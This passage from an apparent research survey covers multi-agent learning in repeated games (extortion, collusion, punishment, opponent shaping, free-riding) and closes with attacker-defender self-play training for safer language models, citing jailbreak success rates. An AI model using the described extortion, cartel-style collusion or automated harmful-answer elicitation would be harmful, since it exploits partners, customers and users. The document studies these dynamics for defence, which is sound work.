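| Always cooperate | Always defect | 40, 0 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate for seven rounds, then defect | 26, 21 | 22, 22 | 1, 36 |

Learners trained with the most cooperative pool and the least cooperative pool end up with the same policy. A developer who looked only at training scores would pick the learner trained with cooperators, which scored 40, but two copies of it earn only 8 points each when they play each other.

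Training against the tit-for-tat pool teaches cooperation, but it can also teach naive trust. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so a learner that cooperates until the last round never has to respond to a defection. A policy that would retaliate and one that would keep cooperating regardless both earn 26 points, so training does not favor either. Against a permanent defector, the trusting policy earns 1 point and the defector earns 36. If the pool included some defectors, the learner would earn more by retaliating.

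Adding a few unconditional cooperators does the opposite, because it gives the learner a reason to look for opponents it can exploit. The learner can defect in round one and cooperate in round two to see whether the opponent retaliates. If it does, it is tit-for-tat, and the learner goes back to cooperating until the last round, for a total of 25. If it doesn't, the learner defects from then on and scores 38. Plain cooperation until the last round scores 26 against either opponent, so testing scores higher on average once unconditional cooperators make up more than one in 13 of the pool.

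A learner may not find these best responses. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which one agent decides how much to give another, and the recipient then rates the donor, which affects how others treat the donor later. A single learner joined a fixed population that rewarded good reputations. Whenever the best policy was to treat partners differently according to their reputations, four standard learning methods settled on treating everyone the same. A method that traced the effect of each action through other agents' responses reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Learning is difficult here because the reward for giving arrives late and through third parties, so a learner may never discover that the pool rewards cooperation.

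### Stable arrangements that harm others

A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by changing its own policy. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high, and defecting means undercutting the other. Two tit-for-tat sellers are in equilibrium if there is at least a two-thirds chance of another round after each one, and together they act as a cartel against their customers. The payoff table doesn't include the customers' losses, and training an exploiter against either seller would not reveal them.

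Agents trained against a pool of reciprocating sellers learn to collude for the same reason that agents trained against a tit-for-tat pool learn to cooperate. Whether the result is desirable depends on who else it affects, so Arumugam and colleagues penalise collusion and harm to others separately from exploitation.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) includes a foraging game with a similar problem. Ordinary agents collect berries worth 3 points. Special agents can also take forbidden berries worth 4, but doing so permanently cuts the value of ordinary berries to 1. A special agent that maximises its own reward has little reason to avoid the forbidden berries.

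Their remedy lets agents fine each other for harmful actions, though an agent that imposes a fine also loses reward. In the foraging game, the agents' total reward was 439 with the full method but 61 without the network that identifies harmful actions. A rule that reduces punishment when it isn't working made almost no difference. The fines change the payoffs as well as the opponents' behaviour, and the researchers set the fines to offset the likely gains from defection. Agents also need a reason to punish other than a reward for punishing. In the Coins game, an older method that gave such a reward led both players to punish every action, and neither learned to collect coins.

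### Cooperation from a mixed pool

Two self-interested learners that train only against each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma often end up defecting. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that adding simple fixed opponents can prevent this, even though most of those opponents are not especially cooperative.

The game lasts 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Each learner plays half its games against another learner and half against a fixed opponent. A fixed opponent's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The training code draws all five at random between 0 and 1.

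The learners get no label identifying their opponent. They are small neural networks with a memory of the whole game, so they can infer the opponent's type from its moves.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with either A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, or predictive policy improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict how games continue. Before each move, PPI simulates the next 15 rounds and shifts probability towards the action with the better predicted result. It then retrains the network on the games it has played. Over ten random seeds, learners of both kinds came to cooperate with each other.

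Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection instead. In one, the researchers removed the fixed opponents, so learners met only other learners. In the other, they kept the mixed pool but told each learner at the start of the game whether it faced another learner or a fixed opponent and, if the opponent was fixed, gave it that opponent's five probabilities. Giving this information to both sides removed cooperation, whereas in a zero-sum game it could only have helped the learner that received it.

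Their explanation has four steps, the first three of which they tested separately:

1. **Variety teaches adaptation.** A PPI agent trained only against fixed opponents learned to identify each one and move to a best response within a single game.
2. **Adaptation makes an agent vulnerable to extortion.** The researchers froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to steer it into cooperating on unequal terms.
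3. **Two extortionists push each other towards cooperation.** When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, both became more cooperative, within games and over the course of training.
4. **The mixed pool supplies both pressures at once.** Fixed opponents keep the learners adaptable, and other learners try to take advantage of that.

Extortion here means making cooperation the other player's best option while keeping most of the benefit. Suppose an extortionist always answers defection with defection, but answers cooperation with cooperation only 80% of the time. A partner that always cooperates earns 0.6 points a round on average, while one that always defects earns about 0. An adaptive partner therefore learns to cooperate, and the extortionist earns 1.2 points a round on average. This fails against an agent that always defects, because that agent doesn't respond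 to incentives.

This suggests why labeling opponents as fixed or learning is harmful. With labels, a learner can adapt to fixed opponents and still defect unconditionally against other learners. Two such learners gain nothing by trying to influence each other. Without labels, a learner has to watch how its opponent responds before deciding what to do, which gives the opponent a chance to influence it.

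The evidence for the whole chain is weaker than the evidence for its parts. Training agents in separate stages shows that each step can happen, but not that the steps cause cooperation when all of them happen at once. Games from early in mixed training fit the explanation, since both learners tried extortion at the start of a game and then became more cooperative. The experiment that removed the mixed pool for PPI also pretrained its network on random moves instead of games between fixed opponents, so it removed two sources of variety.

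The third step was also unreliable with A2C. Across five seeds, pairs of A2C extortionists first moved towards cooperation, but some later collapsed into mutual defection. In the second step, the A2C exploiter earned about 1.25 points a round from its frozen target, compared with about 0.9 for PPI. Its play was irregular, and the researchers suspect it had learned a complex attack on that particular network. All the mixed-pool experiments used one two-player game, small networks and an even split between learners and fixed opponents.

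The learners also cooperated selectively. When a learner identified a fixed opponent that didn't play like tit-for-tat, it mostly defected. Training in the mixed pool led the learners to cooperate with agents that can retaliate, and they probably wouldn't cooperate with a partner that never does.

### A learned rule for shaping opponents

An agent can exploit one opponent and cooperate with another because its training rewarded both. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to update an agent's policy after every match. Their method, DUOS, is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent changes its play to influence what its opponent learns. Many earlier methods require access to the opponent's policy, parameters or payoffs, but after training, DUOS needs only the agent's own payoffs and the moves in its games.

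The initial training mixture for the prisoner's dilemma was:

| Opponent | Share of training |
| --- | --- |
| A copy of itself | 40% |
| A naive learner, which improves its payoff as if its opponent will never change | 40% |
| A player that almost always cooperates | 10% |
| A player that almost always defects | 10% |

Lee and colleagues then ran six more PSRO-style rounds. In each, they trained a new exploiter against the current rule and added it to the opponent pool.

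When DUOS played a naive learner, both cooperated about half the time at first. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%, and DUOS had roughly doubled its payoff at the naive learner's expense. Against a copy of itself, DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% of the final rounds. Copies from different training runs also learned to cooperate with each other.

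The exploitation depended on DUOS changing its policy over time. When Lee and colleagues repeated the matches with DUOS's policy frozen, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Testing a single saved policy could therefore miss this behaviour.

The cooperation is due in large part to DUOS's training objective, which scored self-play games by the average of both players' payoffs instead of each player's own. This made 40% of training a common-payoff game, in which cooperating with a copy is the best policy. Weis and colleagues, by contrast, got cooperation from learners that maximised only their own payoffs. The DUOS result is therefore better evidence that a designer can build cooperation into a training mixture than that self-interest produces it.

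Counting wins can also be misleading in these tournaments. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS had the highest average payoff of nine methods but scored less than its opponent in six of its eight match-ups. A player who wins a match by 2.10 points a round to 1.30 earns less than one who cooperates for 3 points each. In Stag Hunt, two players earn 4 each by hunting a stag together, but either can take a safe 3 by hunting a hare. DUOS, using a rule trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, outscored every opponent in that game but finished fifth of seven.

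Two rival methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, did worse because of a narrower pool. They trained only against naive learners, which yield under pressure. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and crash if neither swerves, both methods learned to drive straight on. They had the lowest scores when playing copies of themselves, and they mostly crashed against DUOS, which didn't swerve either. A version of M-FOS that also trained through self-play cooperated almost fully in the prisoner's dilemma.

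The exploiter rounds reduced DUOS's exploitability in repeated matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144. Because that game is zero-sum, an exploiter that maximises its own payoff also minimises DUOS's, but this may not hold in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaping did not extend to the Coins game, where the learned rule was almost identical to ordinary policy-gradient learning and finished third of five.

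### Free-riding on a shared resource

Each exploiter added to DUOS's training had learned by playing against the then-current rule. In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) tested whether learned exploiters also help a cooperative team deal with a free-rider. Six agents play for 100 steps, and at each step every agent either claims one unit of a resource or yields. A lone claimer gets the whole unit. If several agents claim it, part of it is wasted and they split the rest. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent that has received the least so far.

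A team that always yields shares the resource perfectly until one agent starts claiming everything. Cooperators can reduce what this free-rider gains by competing for the resource. If competition wastes half of a unit, a cooperator that claims it alongside a free-rider gets 0.25 instead of nothing, and the free-rider's share falls from 1 to 0.25. But a team that always competes wastes half the resource even when there is no free-rider. Savcı's agents therefore observe how often the others claim and how much each has received, then decide how strongly to respond.

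Savcı compared three ways of training the team: with one free-rider that learned alongside it, with a population of four such free-riders, and with a league that kept adding new exploiters. Savcı measured exploitation as the free-rider's share of the resource divided by a fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means the free-rider took everything. When competition wasted 30% of a unit, all three methods averaged about 1.48. At 50% waste, they ranged from 1.18 to 1.46, but the confidence intervals overlapped, and the three methods were statistically indistinguishable over five seeds.

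A team trained against a fixed free-rider that always claimed did worse, scoring 1.90 and 2.03 at the same two levels. Savcı concludes that training against an exploiter that learns matters more than the type of pool. Five seeds are too few to show that the three pools are equally good, and the direct comparison covered only the two lower levels of waste. Savcı also describes training with a single free-rider as sensitive to the random seed at low levels of waste, which is a reason to prefer a league despite the similar averages.

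The choice of test opponent matters as well. The table compares free-riders that trained against the finished team with one that always claims.

| Share wasted when agents compete | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team trained against a fixed free-rider, tested with a trained one | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| Team trained with a league, tested with a trained free-rider | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
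| Team trained with a league, tested with one that always claims | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

At high levels of waste, the simplest free-rider, which always claims, took far more than the trained one. League training had taught the team to deter free-riding, so the trained free-rider claimed almost nothing for the first three quarters of a game and then claimed about 65% of the time in the last quarter, when the team had little time left to retaliate. The simplest free-rider doesn't respond to punishment. At 90% waste, a cooperator gets only 0.05 of a unit for competing with it, so the team has little incentive to keep competing.

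A better pool also didn't make up for an unsuitable objective. Savcı gave three existing fairness methods the same league training, and each was either more wasteful or easier to exploit than the new method. Those methods kept their own network designs, so the objective may not explain the whole difference.

### Attackers and defenders in language-model training

Developers can make a language model (the defender) safer by training it against an attacker, a model trained to elicit harmful answers from it. The training also includes harmless requests, because otherwise the defender could succeed by refusing everything. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one model for both roles in their method, Self-RedTeam, and normalise the advantages separately for each role. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues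 (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train separate models because they expect shared parameters to mix up the two objectives. They also make their game, AdvGame, non-zero-sum, because an attacker rewarded for any bad answer could win by making the defender produce gibberish. *MAGIC* (2026) updates separate attacker and defender models in turn. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, extend that approach by storing successful attacks and replaying those that still seem dangerous, so that the defender doesn't lose its resistance to them. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training.

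| Method | Models | Past attacks kept | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-RedTeam | One for both roles | No | 70% → 44% | 99% → 98% |
| MAGIC | Separate | No | 70% → 20% | 99% → 97% |
| DACE | Separate | Yes | 70% → 7% | 99% → 99% |
| AdvGame | Separate | No | 70% → 9% | 100% → 94% |

AdvGame used a different judge, so its figures are best compared with its own starting point. DACE also rewards its attacker for variety, so replay may not explain its whole lead over MAGIC. On a Llama model, AdvGame cut the success rate of attacks from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of harmless requests answered on the same benchmark also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. Training the attacker helped in the Qwen experiments by Paulus and colleagues, where 8.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 16.6% when the attacker learned only the required format. *Tracing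 Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that training the defender too did little to make attacks more varied. Late in training, 83% to 88% of attacks shared a common opening, compared with 80% to 92% against a frozen defender. The updated defenders refused at most one more of 56 harmless requests than the original model, though each update was short. Robustness to unfamiliar kinds of attack also remains limited. DACE trained on single messages, and attacks spread over a whole conversation still succeeded for 79.1% of harmful requests, down from 94.9% before training.
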